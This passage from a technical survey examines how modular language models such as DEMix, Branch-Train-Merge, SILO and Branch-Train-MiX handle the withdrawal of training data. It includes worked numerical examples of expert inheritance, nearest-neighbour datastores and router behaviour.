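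The DEMix test did include such a baseline, and its figures are surprisingly close to these. Switching off a DEMix expert raised average perplexity by 57%, and retraining without the domain left it 68% above the full model's. The first figure is close to the eight-domain seed's 55%, and the second lies within the range of the other four seeds. The two systems differ in too many ways for this to count as a measurement, but it suggests that a seed model trained on the withdrawn corpus can retain about as much knowledge of it as DEMix's shared parameters do.

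### The deletion guarantee

Early in their paper, Li and colleagues state that removing an expert "guarantees the associated data will be fully ablated" and that the data can never influence later predictions. When they present the removal test, they add the condition that the seed corpus must not have included the domain. Their main experiments don't meet this condition, because the seed model was trained on all eight domains. Removing the court-opinions expert from that system would leave seven experts whose parameters were still partly shaped by court opinions.

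As a claim about training data, the guarantee holds if the seed model never trained on the removed corpus and there is only one round of branching. If the seed trained only on Wikipedia, for example, the news expert's parameters depend only on Wikipedia and news articles, so deleting the law expert leaves no parameter that the law corpus influenced. Using the Wikipedia seed raises perplexity by about half a point compared with the eight-domain seed. Even with a JavaScript seed, the system had slightly lower perplexity on the training domains than the ordinary transformer (19.2 against 19.8). A developer who expects to have to withdraw a corpus would therefore lose little performance by keeping it out of the seed phase.

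Li and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that the effect of deletion may depend on how much the removed domain overlaps with the others. A clean seed doesn't solve this problem. Wikipedia has many articles on medicine and law, and C4 probably contains some of the same web pages as the WebText and RealNews domains. If a withdrawn document also appears in the seed corpus, the model keeps what it learned from that copy.

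### Inheritance between experts

Li and colleagues then extended the system to 64 domains, in four batches of 8, 8, 16 and 32. They trained the seed model on the pooled text of the first batch, which was the original eight domains. Each expert in a later batch started from a weighted average of all the experts trained before it, with larger weights for those that best predicted the new domain. This greatly reduced the training needed. Together, the 64 experts did about as well as a single transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and used roughly 40% as much compute.

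This way of starting new experts breaks the guarantee even if the seed is clean. For example, suppose there are three experts, each with a single parameter, and training always moves that parameter halfway towards the best value for the expert's domain.

1. The seed model has the value 1.0. The best value for law is 3.0, so the law expert ends at 2.0. The best value for news is 0, so the news expert ends at 0.5.
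2. The developer adds an expert for commercial contracts. It starts from an average with a weight of 0.6 on the law expert and 0.4 on the news expert, which is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.4.
3. The best value for contracts is 2.0, so training moves the contracts expert from 1.4 to 1.7.
4. The owner of the court opinions withdraws them, and the developer deletes the law expert.

The deleted court opinions still affect the contracts expert, although it never trained on them. Without them, it would have started from the news expert alone, at 0.5, and training would have moved it to 1.25. Its actual value differs from that by 0.45. The news expert is unaffected because it never depended on the law expert.

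The developer can't repair this by subtracting the law expert's contribution. The law corpus moved the law expert by 1.0, and 0.6 of that went into the starting average, but subtracting 0.6 from 1.7 gives 1.1 instead of 1.25. Later training overwrote part of the contribution, and the news expert would have had a larger weight without the law expert. The general reason, which Bourtoule and colleagues give in their account of SISA, is that every training update depends on the updates before it. As in SISA, the remedy is to retrain from an earlier state, here by restarting the contracts expert from the news expert.

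In the 64-domain system, only the last 32 experts can be deleted without retraining others, because no other expert was built from them. If someone withdrew a corpus from the third batch, the developer would have to retrain all 32 experts in the fourth. At 20 GPU-hours each, that would take 640 GPU-hours, a quarter of the compute used to train the whole system. Withdrawing a corpus from the second batch would affect 48 later experts. Withdrawing one from the initial batch would affect every expert, since it was also part of the seed corpus.

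Li and colleagues ran no removal test on the 64-domain system, so it is unknown how much knowledge passes from one expert to another through the starting averages. It may often be very little. The weights they measured on test text were concentrated on a few experts. If the weights in the starting averages were similarly concentrated, an expert for Java code would have received almost nothing from the one for court opinions. A developer could also set the smallest weights to zero and record which experts each new one came from. Any traces of another expert's knowledge would then be largest between related domains, such as law and contracts, where the owner of a withdrawn corpus also has the most reason to care.

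The longer list of domains also makes overlap more common. It includes US court opinions and Supreme Court opinions, general Amazon reviews alongside reviews of books and clothing, and medical papers alongside COVID-19 papers. Deleting the law expert would leave an expert trained entirely on Supreme Court opinions, some of which are probably also in the law expert's training data.

### Deletion after averaging

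A developer who has averaged the experts into one model no longer has a separate law expert to delete. If the original experts are still on file, the developer can calculate a new average without the law expert, using new weights. Otherwise, the developer has to recreate the law expert and subtract it from the average. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) describe the requirements in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*. Retraining must reproduce the expert's weights exactly, which requires the same random choices, software and hardware. The developer must also have kept the withdrawn data in order to retrain on it. This method covers only what the experts learned after branching, not what the seed model already knew.

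Averaging only some of the experts' weights raises the same issue. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) merges experts into one MoE model and averages the weights it does not keep separate. After an expert is deleted, the paper recommends keeping the average that still includes that expert's weights only if perfect unlearning is not needed.

A new average without the law expert contains no training on court opinions if the seed model wasn't trained on them and no expert inherited from another. This doesn't establish that the average performs like a single model trained without court opinions. Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence on that question in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. They trained copies of a 130-million-parameter seed model on separate portions of academic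 papers or Wikipedia, averaged the copies in pairs, and compared each average with a single model trained on both portions. On text from other sources, the perplexities of the averages and the single models had a correlation of 0.96 for academic papers and 0.99 for Wikipedia. On held-out text from the training portions, the correlations were lower, at 0.85 and 0.95.

The higher figures apply here, since a withdrawn domain becomes text from another source. But a high correlation means that the averages rank the possible combinations of data correctly, which they could do even if they were all several points too high. Na and colleagues also compared only combinations with the same number of portions. Deleting an expert changes that number, and they say they did not check such a case.

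### Clusters instead of sources

Branch-Train-Merge needs to know where each document came from, and large web crawls often don't record this in a useful form. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, therefore let an algorithm find the domains. It works as follows:

1. Turn each document into a vector based on how often it uses each word, with less weight on words that are common everywhere.
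2. Group the vectors with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each document to the nearest one. A constraint keeps the groups about equal in size while the algorithm places the centres.
3. Copy a seed model once per cluster and train each copy on its cluster. The seed here was OPT, an existing language model from Meta.
4. When someone uses the system, turn the text so far into a vector $h_x$ and give expert $j$, whose cluster has the centre $h_j$, a weight that falls with distance:

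$$w_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_x - h_j\rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest clusters, and the developer can keep only the few largest weights. The router consists only of the word statistics and the list of cluster centres. Deleting an expert removes its centre from the list, and text that would have gone to that expert goes to the experts with the next nearest centres.

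In a system trained on C4 split into 32 clusters, every expert did best on its own cluster, while experts trained on random clusters did worse than a single model. Gururangan and colleagues also found that some experts, such as one for text about apps and phones, did poorly on all the other clusters. They infer that a developer could delete such experts to filter out unwanted output without much harm to the rest of the system, but they leave testing this to future work.

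The result supports only half of that inference. If an expert is bad at everything outside its cluster, deleting it won't hurt the system's performance elsewhere. Whether deletion also removes the unwanted content depends on how well the other experts handle that cluster. The most typical words of one C4 cluster are "patients", "treatment", "body", "cancer" and "pain", and those of another include "health", "care" and "medical". Deleting the first cluster's expert would leave the second's, which had probably trained on plenty of related text.

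Clustering also changes what a developer can withdraw, because it groups documents by vocabulary, whereas a licence covers a source. When Gururangan and colleagues clustered a large collection of academic papers, those labelled political science or environmental science mostly fell into one cluster each, but computer science and physics papers were spread over several. If a publisher withdrew its computer science papers, the developer would have to delete or retrain several experts, and each deletion would also remove papers from publishers who had withdrawn nothing. Clusters are more useful for removing a subject, such as pornography, which has a C4 cluster largely to itself.

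The data claim also becomes harder to satisfy. The withdrawn documents may have helped to place the cluster centres, which determine which documents every other expert trains on. Kuo and colleagues make this point about another method that groups data by content, where removing one contributor can change the groups, so exact removal may require rerunning the whole procedure. A developer could avoid this by placing the centres using only text that nobody is likely to withdraw. A small amount of such text could be enough, since Gururangan and colleagues used only a small sample of each corpus for this step.

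The choice of seed also affects what deleting an expert can remove. Gururangan and colleagues compared clusters with source labels on eight datasets and found almost no difference, with a perplexity of 8.3 for clusters, 8.4 for source labels and 8.5 for a single model. But OPT, the seed, had already trained on all eight datasets, so deleting an expert from either system could not have completely removed that expert's corpus. For their main experiments, they chose corpora that differed from OPT's training text, but one of these was C4, and OPT had trained on other pages from the same web crawl.

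Gururangan and colleagues suggest combining source labels with clusters in future work. One way to do this would be to cluster each licensed corpus separately, so that each expert is trained on text from a single owner. The developer could then delete all the experts for one licence without affecting those trained on anyone else's text, but the clusters would be smaller, so each expert would have less training data.

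## SILO (2023): restricted text kept in a datastore

DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge both store what they learn from a corpus in trained weights, so a developer who has to withdraw a single document must delete or retrain a whole expert. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training the weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, which no one is likely to withdraw. Restricted text, such as copyrighted novels and news, goes into a datastore that the system searches each time it makes a prediction. The datastore replaces the experts, and a developer can delete a document from it without retraining.

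### The licensed corpus

Min and colleagues built the Open License Corpus from 228 billion tokens of text that they judged to carry little legal risk. Public-domain text makes up 31 billion of the tokens, mostly court opinions and other legal documents. Code and online discussions under permissive software licences add 68 billion. The remaining 129 billion come from sources that require credit to the author, including Wikipedia and many scientific papers.

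SILO's main experiments leave out text whose license requires credit, because nobody has settled what giving credit would mean for a language model. The main model has 1.3 billion parameters. Its training corpus of 99.6 billion tokens is 59% code, 27% legal text, 2.9% books and 0.2% news.

This is an unusual mix of training text for a general-purpose model, and it affected the results without a datastore. Min and colleagues compared the model with Pythia, a model of similar size trained with similar computing power on the Pile, which consists mostly of restricted text. The two had about equal perplexity on court opinions, at 5.7 for SILO and 5.6 for Pythia. SILO did worse on news, at 23.3 against 12.0, and on company emails, at 13.2 against 6.9. Across 14 test domains, SILO averaged 17.3 and Pythia 11.4.

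### Prediction from nearest neighbours

Min and colleagues tested two existing ways of using a datastore. The more effective one is the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained model over every document in the datastore. At each position, save the vector that the model computes from the preceding text, together with the token that actually came next.
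2. When predicting new text, compute the same kind of vector for the text so far and find the $k$ saved vectors closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight that shrinks with distance, and add up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token.
4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the model's own.

In symbols, with $f(x)$ for the vector of the current text $x$, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the saved vector and next token of neighbour $i$:

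$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d(k_i, f(x))/\tau}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))/\tau}}$$

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of $k$ neighbours, $d$ is distance, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall as distance grows. The constant $\lambda$ is the share of the prediction that comes from the trained weights. (Khandelwal and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the neighbours instead.)

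Suppose the text so far is "The striker has signed a new contract with", and the model, trained mostly on code and law, gives "Arsenal" a probability of 0.01. The three nearest neighbours come from three news articles and are at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The next word is "Arsenal" in the first two and "Chelsea" in the third. With $\tau = 1$, the neighbours' weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the datastore gives "Arsenal" a probability of 0.91. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the final probability is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.91, or 0.46.

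Now the publisher of the closest article withdraws it. The other two move up, and a new third neighbour, whose next word is "Everton", enters at a distance of 4. Only the second article, now the closest, still supports "Arsenal". Its weight is 0.665, and the final probability of "Arsenal" falls to 0.34. The withdrawn article no longer affects this figure, but the system still predicts the right club because another publisher reported the same signing.

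### Passages placed in the prompt

The other method adds stored text to the model's input. Min and colleagues split the stored documents into blocks of 1,024 tokens, use a standard keyword-matching formula called BM25 to find the block most similar to the current text, and place that block before the text. The model then predicts the next token as usual. This is a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many commercial systems use to answer questions from a company's documents.

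Adding a retrieved passage to the model's input is faster than nearest-neighbour prediction and works with models whose internal vectors are inaccessible. But the passage helps only if the model can use it well, which is harder for a model trained on hardly any news or fiction.

### Perplexity with a datastore

Min and colleagues built a separate datastore for each of eight domains that the licensed corpus covers poorly or not at all. The table gives test perplexities for these domains. Its token counts are for the nearest-neighbour datastores, which they capped at 1,024 million tokens. Some datastores for retrieved passages were larger.

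| Domain | Stored tokens (millions) | No datastore | Passage in prompt | Nearest neighbours | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 1,024 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Grant abstracts | 72 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 1,024 | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 382 | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 1,024 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron emails | 45 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
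| Amazon reviews | 1,024 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 520 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Nearest-neighbour prediction closes about 91% of the average gap with Pythia, while retrieved passages close 27%. The 91% average somewhat overstates how well nearest-neighbour prediction works, because large gains on news, emails and clinical notes offset much weaker results elsewhere. It closes only 28% of the gap on books and 52% on Wikipedia.

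The pattern fits Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that the method helps most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Emails repeat signatures and forwarded messages, and clinical notes probably reuse a lot of standard wording, whereas a novel rarely repeats sentences from other novels.

The comparison also favours SILO because each datastore comes from the same collection as its test text. The Pile has no separate news collection, so Pythia had less closely matched text to learn from. Min and colleagues did not test a single datastore covering all the domains, which a general-purpose product would need.

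The nearest-neighbour datastores improved classification as well as perplexity. Across ten tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, they raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for Pythia without a datastore.

### Deleting a document

For nearest-neighbour prediction, deleting a document means deleting the saved vector and next token for every position in it. A 100,000-token novel has 100,000 entries, so the developer needs a record of which document each entry came from. If the developer ran several documents through the model as one continuous text, the vectors near the start of the next document may depend on the end of the deleted one, and the developer has to recompute them.

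To remove text that SILO would place in the prompt, the developer deletes the blocks that contain it and updates the keyword index. SILO's blocks overlap by about half, so nearly every sentence appears in two of them, and the developer has to delete both.

After either kind of deletion, the data claim holds exactly. The weights depend only on the licensed corpus, and each stored entry depends only on those weights and its own document. Deleting the novel's entries therefore leaves the weights and the remaining entries as they would be if the novel had never been stored. Because the system after deletion is the same as the trained-without baseline, the developer doesn't need a separate baseline to check the claim. The removal share is 1 by construction, provided that adding the document changed perplexity.

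A withdrawn novel can leave a trace in the search index, though. Comparing each new vector with a billion stored ones would be too slow, so Min and colleagues group the stored vectors around 4,096 centres and search only the nearest groups. They place the centres using a sample of a million stored vectors, so the novel can affect their positions, as in the clustered version of Branch-Train-Merge. In SILO, this can slightly change which neighbours the system finds for other text, but rebuilding the index removes the effect. Min and colleagues also tuned $k$, $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on text from each domain, so a developer may have to set these again.

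Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues argue in *Ghost Echoes* (2026) that such traces are a real problem in vector databases, the commercial software for this kind of search. Many of these databases link each record to its neighbours in a graph, and deleting a record doesn't restore the links that would have existed without it. In 270 trials on five systems, no deleted record came back in a search. But in 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting a record shifted the average position of the top five results more than deleting a similar record from outside the top five did.

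The shift in the average is weak evidence of a trace. Removing the top result always brings a new record into the top five, so the average would normally move even after a perfect deletion. Mukkuzhi and colleagues had no comparison database that had never contained the record. Rebuilding the whole index did not remove the shift, which suggests that leftover links weren't the main cause.

### The Harry Potter test

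Min and colleagues demonstrated opt-out with the seven Harry Potter novels. For each novel, they measured perplexity on its text with two datastores of 1,024 million tokens, both drawn from Books3, a large collection of mostly copyrighted books. One datastore included the other six novels, and the other included no Harry Potter novels.

Average perplexity over the seven novels was 12.9 with the other six in the datastore and 16.5 without them. It was 17.4 with no datastore, and Pythia scored 10.1. Removing the other novels raised perplexity by amounts ranging from 2.2 points for the first book to 4.3 for the second.

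Removing the six novels from the datastore eliminates most of its benefit. The remaining 0.9-point improvement over the model without a datastore comes from other books in the collection. Most of that is probably general help with fiction, although Books3 may also contain guides to the series or books that quote it.

The design is slightly unusual for a removal test because it measures how well the system predicts a book that was never stored. It shows that stored novels help the system predict a sequel that shares their names and phrases. In one example, the system predicted "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, in a sentence from the sixth book by matching that sentence to a passage in the fourth. An author who withdraws a novel would also want to know how much better the system predicts that novel while it is in the datastore. That improvement should be much larger, because the system could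 use nearest-neighbour search to match the text to itself and continue it nearly word for word.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO doesn't prevent such copying while the text is stored. They say a developer may still need permission to store the text, though they think attribution and opt-out would strengthen a fair-use defence in the United States.

### What the deletion leaves behind

Deleting a novel from the datastore doesn't remove what other people wrote about it, some of which may be in the licensed corpus and therefore in the weights. SILO's main model trained on comments from the technology forum Hacker News, where people discuss and quote books. The version that includes sources requiring credit also trained on Wikipedia, which has plot summaries of well-known novels. Public-domain court opinions in copyright cases may also quote the disputed passages at length.

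The weights may also have learned from another copy of the deleted document, as with Branch-Train-Merge's seed corpus. Min and colleagues trained on permissively licensed GitHub code and built their GitHub datastore from the Pile. They cite an estimate that about 13% of the Pile's GitHub code has a permissive licence, so some code could be in both the training data and the datastore.

People whose text is in the licensed corpus cannot withdraw it from the trained model. Branch-Train-Merge could delete court opinions along with their expert, but SILO cannot. This also affects privacy because Min and colleagues did not filter personal information out of the corpus. Such text has to be removed before training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers did this carefully by applying websites' current opt-outs to pages collected earlier, though opt-outs made after training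 come too late to affect the model.

Other stored documents can also supply the deleted information, as in the football example. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, measured how often this happens in a related design, a 382-million-parameter model built to look facts up in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Each entry is a short statement such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." They deleted facts along with any entries that stated the same fact under other names, then asked the model about those facts with the database switched off and on.

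With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests. With it on, the rate was 0.7% for the model's original database, but 13.6% for small databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with related entries, such as one giving Washington as the seat of government. Before deletion, the model had answered about 33% of the questions on those small databases correctly, so it kept a good share of its ability. The small databases were designed to be difficult, and the search returned the closest entry even when nothing matched well, so 13.6% is probably high for ordinary use. Very little of the leakage came from the weights, and the amount depended on how thoroughly someone had searched the database for other versions of the fact.

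SILO makes that search easier than a model with trained experts does, because a developer can list the stored passages that contributed to any prediction. Before confirming a deletion, the developer could run the withdrawn text through the system and see which other documents still help to predict it.

### Storage, speed and weaker learning

The first drawback is storage. Each token in the nearest-neighbour datastore needs a vector of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the largest datastores would take up about 4 terabytes. Min and colleagues compress each vector to 64 bytes, reducing the total to about 65 gigabytes plus some overhead. In a test on Wikipedia with a smaller datastore, the compression raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.8.

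Speed is a bigger problem. On one graphics processor, the model without a datastore handled 1,829 tokens per second. Retrieving passages from the full Wikipedia datastore cut this to 420. With nearest neighbours, the speed fell to 71 when the system searched one group of vectors for each token and to 27 when it searched four. Perplexity was 14.6 with one group and 14.2 with four. Min and colleagues note that their machine had a very slow disk, so better hardware would narrow the difference in speed.

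The system also learns less from stored text than it would by training on it, at least when that text is unlike the training corpus. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a datastore of books, its perplexity on books fell from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books scored 11.89. Storing text worked better than training on it when both the datastore and the training text came from Wikipedia. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of 3 billion more, had a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. SILO's stored text is usually unlike its training corpus, because the restricted text is what the licensed corpus lacks.

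Min and colleagues traced most of SILO's remaining gap to the model that makes the ordinary prediction. Replacing that model with Pythia helped a lot, while using Pythia only to compute the search vectors helped much less. So a model trained on code and law can match similar passages of fiction fairly well, even though it continues them poorly.

Perplexity may also overstate the benefit. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested nearest-neighbour prediction on 22 datasets, with models of seven to eight billion parameters. The method helped with tasks that depend on memory but not with those that need reasoning, and even correct answers often came from accidental word matches. FlexOlmo instead trains an expert on the restricted text, which lets the model learn from that text in its weights but makes deletion less precise.

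### Larger datastores

In Min and colleagues' tests, perplexity kept falling as the datastores grew, and they suggested expanding them from a billion tokens to trillions. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) used an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. On tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, a small model with the datastore could beat a larger one without it, and indexing the text took less compute than training on it. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) cautions that a fair comparison must also count storage, searching and the longer prompts that retrieved passages create.

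More recent results suggest that datastore size matters less than Min and colleagues hoped. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and placed five retrieved passages in the prompt. A datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest improvement they measured. For a model of SILO's size, that is 1.3 billion tokens, only slightly more than its largest nearest-neighbour datastores held. But the study used general web text and question-answering tests, so a datastore closely matched to its domain may keep improving results as it grows past that point.

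They also found that retrieval was a poor substitute for training in models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter. SILO's main model was trained on far more, roughly 190 tokens per parameter, although few of those tokens resembled the text in its datastores.

Developers also have a reason to store text the model has already trained on. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieving from a model's own training data improved its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, about as much as training with five times the compute would. In Singh and colleagues' larger models, reused training text gave 72–92% of the benefit of new text.

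That helps performance but defeats the purpose of SILO's split, because deleting a document from the datastore then leaves what the weights learned from it. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers decide in advance which text a model should learn and which it should only look up. Their aim is efficiency, but a developer who expects some text to be withdrawn could divide the text by licence in the same way.

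## Branch-Train-MiX (2024): joint training after the merge

Branch-Train-Merge and SILO both keep a corpus in a part of the system that a developer can remove. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues gave up some of that separation for performance. They trained separate experts as in Branch-Train-Merge, combined them into one MoE model, and then trained it on all the domains together. A single model takes less compute to run than a collection of models, and developers can fine-tune it further, for example to follow instructions. But the joint training updates nearly every parameter with text from every domain, so deleting the code expert no longer removes the influence of the code corpus.

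### Building one model from four

The seed model was Llama-2 7B, a general-purpose model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make three copies of the seed model.
2. Train one copy on mathematics (201 billion tokens), one on code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion), with no exchange of updates.
3. Build an MoE model in which every block has four experts: the feedforward networks of the three trained copies and of the original Llama-2. Average all the other parameters, including attention and embeddings.
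4. Add a new router to each block.
5. Train the whole model on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the sources.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues averaged the attention parameters on the assumption that attention is less specialised by domain than the feedforward networks. They expected the averaged weights to be imperfect and relied on the joint fine-tuning in step 5 to repair them.

The router uses the two highest-scoring experts for each token. Suppose that for a token in a line of code, the scores are 2.0 for the code expert, 1.0 for maths, 0.5 for Llama-2 and 0.2 for Wikipedia. The code expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the maths expert 0.27. To delete the code expert, a developer would remove its feedforward networks and its row in every router. The top two would then be maths and Llama-2, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

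The model would use 19.7 billion parameters on a token if it ran all four experts, and 6.7 billion if it ran one. Each expert therefore has about 4.3 billion parameters and the shared part has about 2.4 billion, so deleting one expert removes about 22% of the model's parameters.

The data for joint fine-tuning was 40% code, 30% mathematics, 19% text from Llama-2's original training and 10% Wikipedia. The code portion was about 32 billion tokens, in addition to the 210 billion used to train the code expert.

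The finished model averaged 47.9 over five groups of tests, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 and 43.4 for the same experts used as separate models, as in Branch-Train-Merge. Most of the gain over the separate models was in factual knowledge (41.0 against 26.9), because the maths and code experts had lost a lot of general knowledge during their own training. The finished model was slightly worse than the separate models on code (34.0 against 36.6).

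These scores don't show whether the experts stayed specialised, because a model that started with no domain experts did almost as well. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it from four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward networks, skipped the separate training and used the whole budget for joint training. It averaged 47.3 with slightly more computation.

### Which experts the router uses

Routers of this kind have a common failure. An expert that never makes the top two gets no updates, and neither does its row in the router, so it stays unused. Researchers call it a dead expert. The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the training objective that penalises uneven use:

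$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\, p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $u_i$ is the average weight that expert $i$ receives over a batch of tokens, and $p_i$ is the average weight it would receive if the router kept all four scores instead of the top two. If the weight is spread evenly over four experts, every $u_i$ and $p_i$ is 1/4 and the penalty is $\alpha$. If one expert receives all the weight, the penalty is $4\alpha$. Sukhbaatar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for their main model.

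Branch-Train-MiX then recorded which experts the router chose on each kind of test. Without load balancing, the models relied heavily on the maths expert for every kind of task. The probability of routing a token to the code expert fell to zero, even on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

With load balancing, the code expert was used again and became the dominant expert on both code and maths. Grade-school maths word problems went mostly to the code and Llama-2 experts, though a harder set of maths problems relied more on the maths expert. Factual questions went mostly to the Wikipedia expert, and commonsense reasoning used the maths and Llama-2 experts about equally.

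Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that domain specialisation "partially remains" after joint fine-tuning. That seems fair for Wikipedia, and for code in the balanced model. But whether the model used its code expert for everything technical or for nothing depended on a small penalty term, so the label "code expert" is a poor guide to what deleting the expert would do. Deleting it would probably damage grade-school maths as well as code in the balanced model, but would change almost nothing in the unbalanced one, which could still write code.

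### Freezing, splitting and blending the experts

The table covers shorter runs, each with 10 billion tokens of joint fine-tuning instead of 80 billion. It shows the percentage of problems solved on grade-school maths and on HumanEval, followed by the average over five tests.

| Variant | Maths | Programming | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with load balancing | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
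| No load balancing | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| No load balancing, experts frozen | 34.8 | 18.3 | 34.7 |
| Experts split in half, 4 of 8 halves active | 29.6 | 26.8 | 34.5 |
| Experts split in half, 2 of 8 halves active | 22.0 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| Experts blended | 13.9 | 17.1 | 22.2 |

In the frozen variant, joint fine-tuning trained only the router, attention and other shared parameters. The average score barely changed (34.7 against 34.6). Sukhbaatar and colleagues infer that the experts had learned enough about their domains before the merge, and that joint fine-tuning mainly trains the other parameters.

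This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the experts separate, since freezing them doesn't appear to hurt performance. It doesn't show that the experts stay the same when they are free to change, because two models can score equally well with different knowledge in each part. The run was also short. On the same five tests, the balanced model rose from 34.7 after 10 billion tokens to 37.7 after the full 80 billion, so it still had much to learn from joint fine-tuning. Nobody has reported whether freezing would be as harmless over the longer run.

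The blended variant split each expert's feedforward networks into four pieces and gave each new expert one piece from every domain. The average score fell from 34.7 to 22.2. So at the time of merging, the domain networks work as units, and their parts can't be swapped freely.

But blending also split up each domain's network. With two of the four blended experts active, a token passed through only half of each network. The split variants suggest that this matters. The score hardly fell when four of eight halves could be active, which let the router reassemble a whole domain network, but it fell to 28.0 when only two could be active. So the blending result is better evidence that a feedforward network needs all its parts than that the experts remain specialists after 80 billion tokens of shared training.

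The runs without load balancing also come close to an accidental deletion test, because the code expert was apparently idle and an unused expert has the same effect as a deleted one. Llama-2, the seed model, solved 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model without load balancing solved 32, or 30 with its experts frozen as well, so its programming stayed well above the seed's level. The frozen maths expert could not have learned any code during joint fine-tuning, so the extra ability must come from what that expert had already learned (its own corpus included some code) or from the shared parameters. The balanced model solved 45, so the code expert clearly adds something when the router uses it.

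### Specialisation in ordinary MoE models

Unlike Branch-Train-MiX, which starts with domain experts, ordinary MoE models train all their experts jointly from the beginning, so they give some idea of what prolonged joint training leads to.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines individual neurons in the experts of six such models. These neurons are the intermediate values that a feedforward network computes between its matrix multiplications. A neuron's importance for a domain depends on how strongly it responds to that domain's text, how much weight the router gives its expert, and how much it affects the output. For each domain, such as code, medicine or chat, the researchers selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer.

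Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of their selected neurons. Samples from different domains shared only 15–24%, still above the roughly 6% expected by chance. Some neurons are therefore specialised, and they are spread unevenly across the experts. For a typical domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons important only for that domain.

Deleting those experts would still be an imprecise way to remove the domain. Only 28–40% of the neurons selected for each domain were important to that domain alone, and the experts that held the selected neurons also processed text from other domains.

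*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) tried a deletion of this kind. For each domain, the researchers removed the experts that ranked among the 128 most used there but not in any other domain. Removing the maths experts lowered a maths competition score from 77.1 to 67.3, removing the code experts lowered a programming score from 63.3 to 55.7, and removing the science experts lowered a science score from 70.9 to 59.1. Scores in the other domains moved by at most 2.3 points. The deletions were well targeted, but each lowered the score in its own domain by only 12–17%.

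The neuron study, which followed OLMoE and OpenMoE through pre-training, also warns against reading too much into routing. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the ranking of experts by importance was more stable than the ranking of neurons. In some stretches, at most 5% of the routing moved between experts while the ranking of the neurons inside them changed considerably. Between the first and last checkpoints, the neuron rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

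Training on 80 billion tokens at the end probably changes a model less than pre-training from scratch does. But even if the Branch-Train-MiX router had sent all code to the code expert throughout, the routing record would not show that the expert's contents had stayed the same, or that the other experts had learned nothing about code.

Developers can encourage the experts in a jointly trained model to separate more cleanly by domain without using domain labels. In a standard MoE model, the router selects experts for each token independently. *EMO* (2026) instead has the router select a pool of experts for each document and restricts all the document's tokens to that pool. Since a document usually belongs to one domain, groups of experts come to specialise together. This addresses the scattering of domains over experts, but it doesn't guarantee which corpus trained which parameter.

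### What a deleted expert leaves behind

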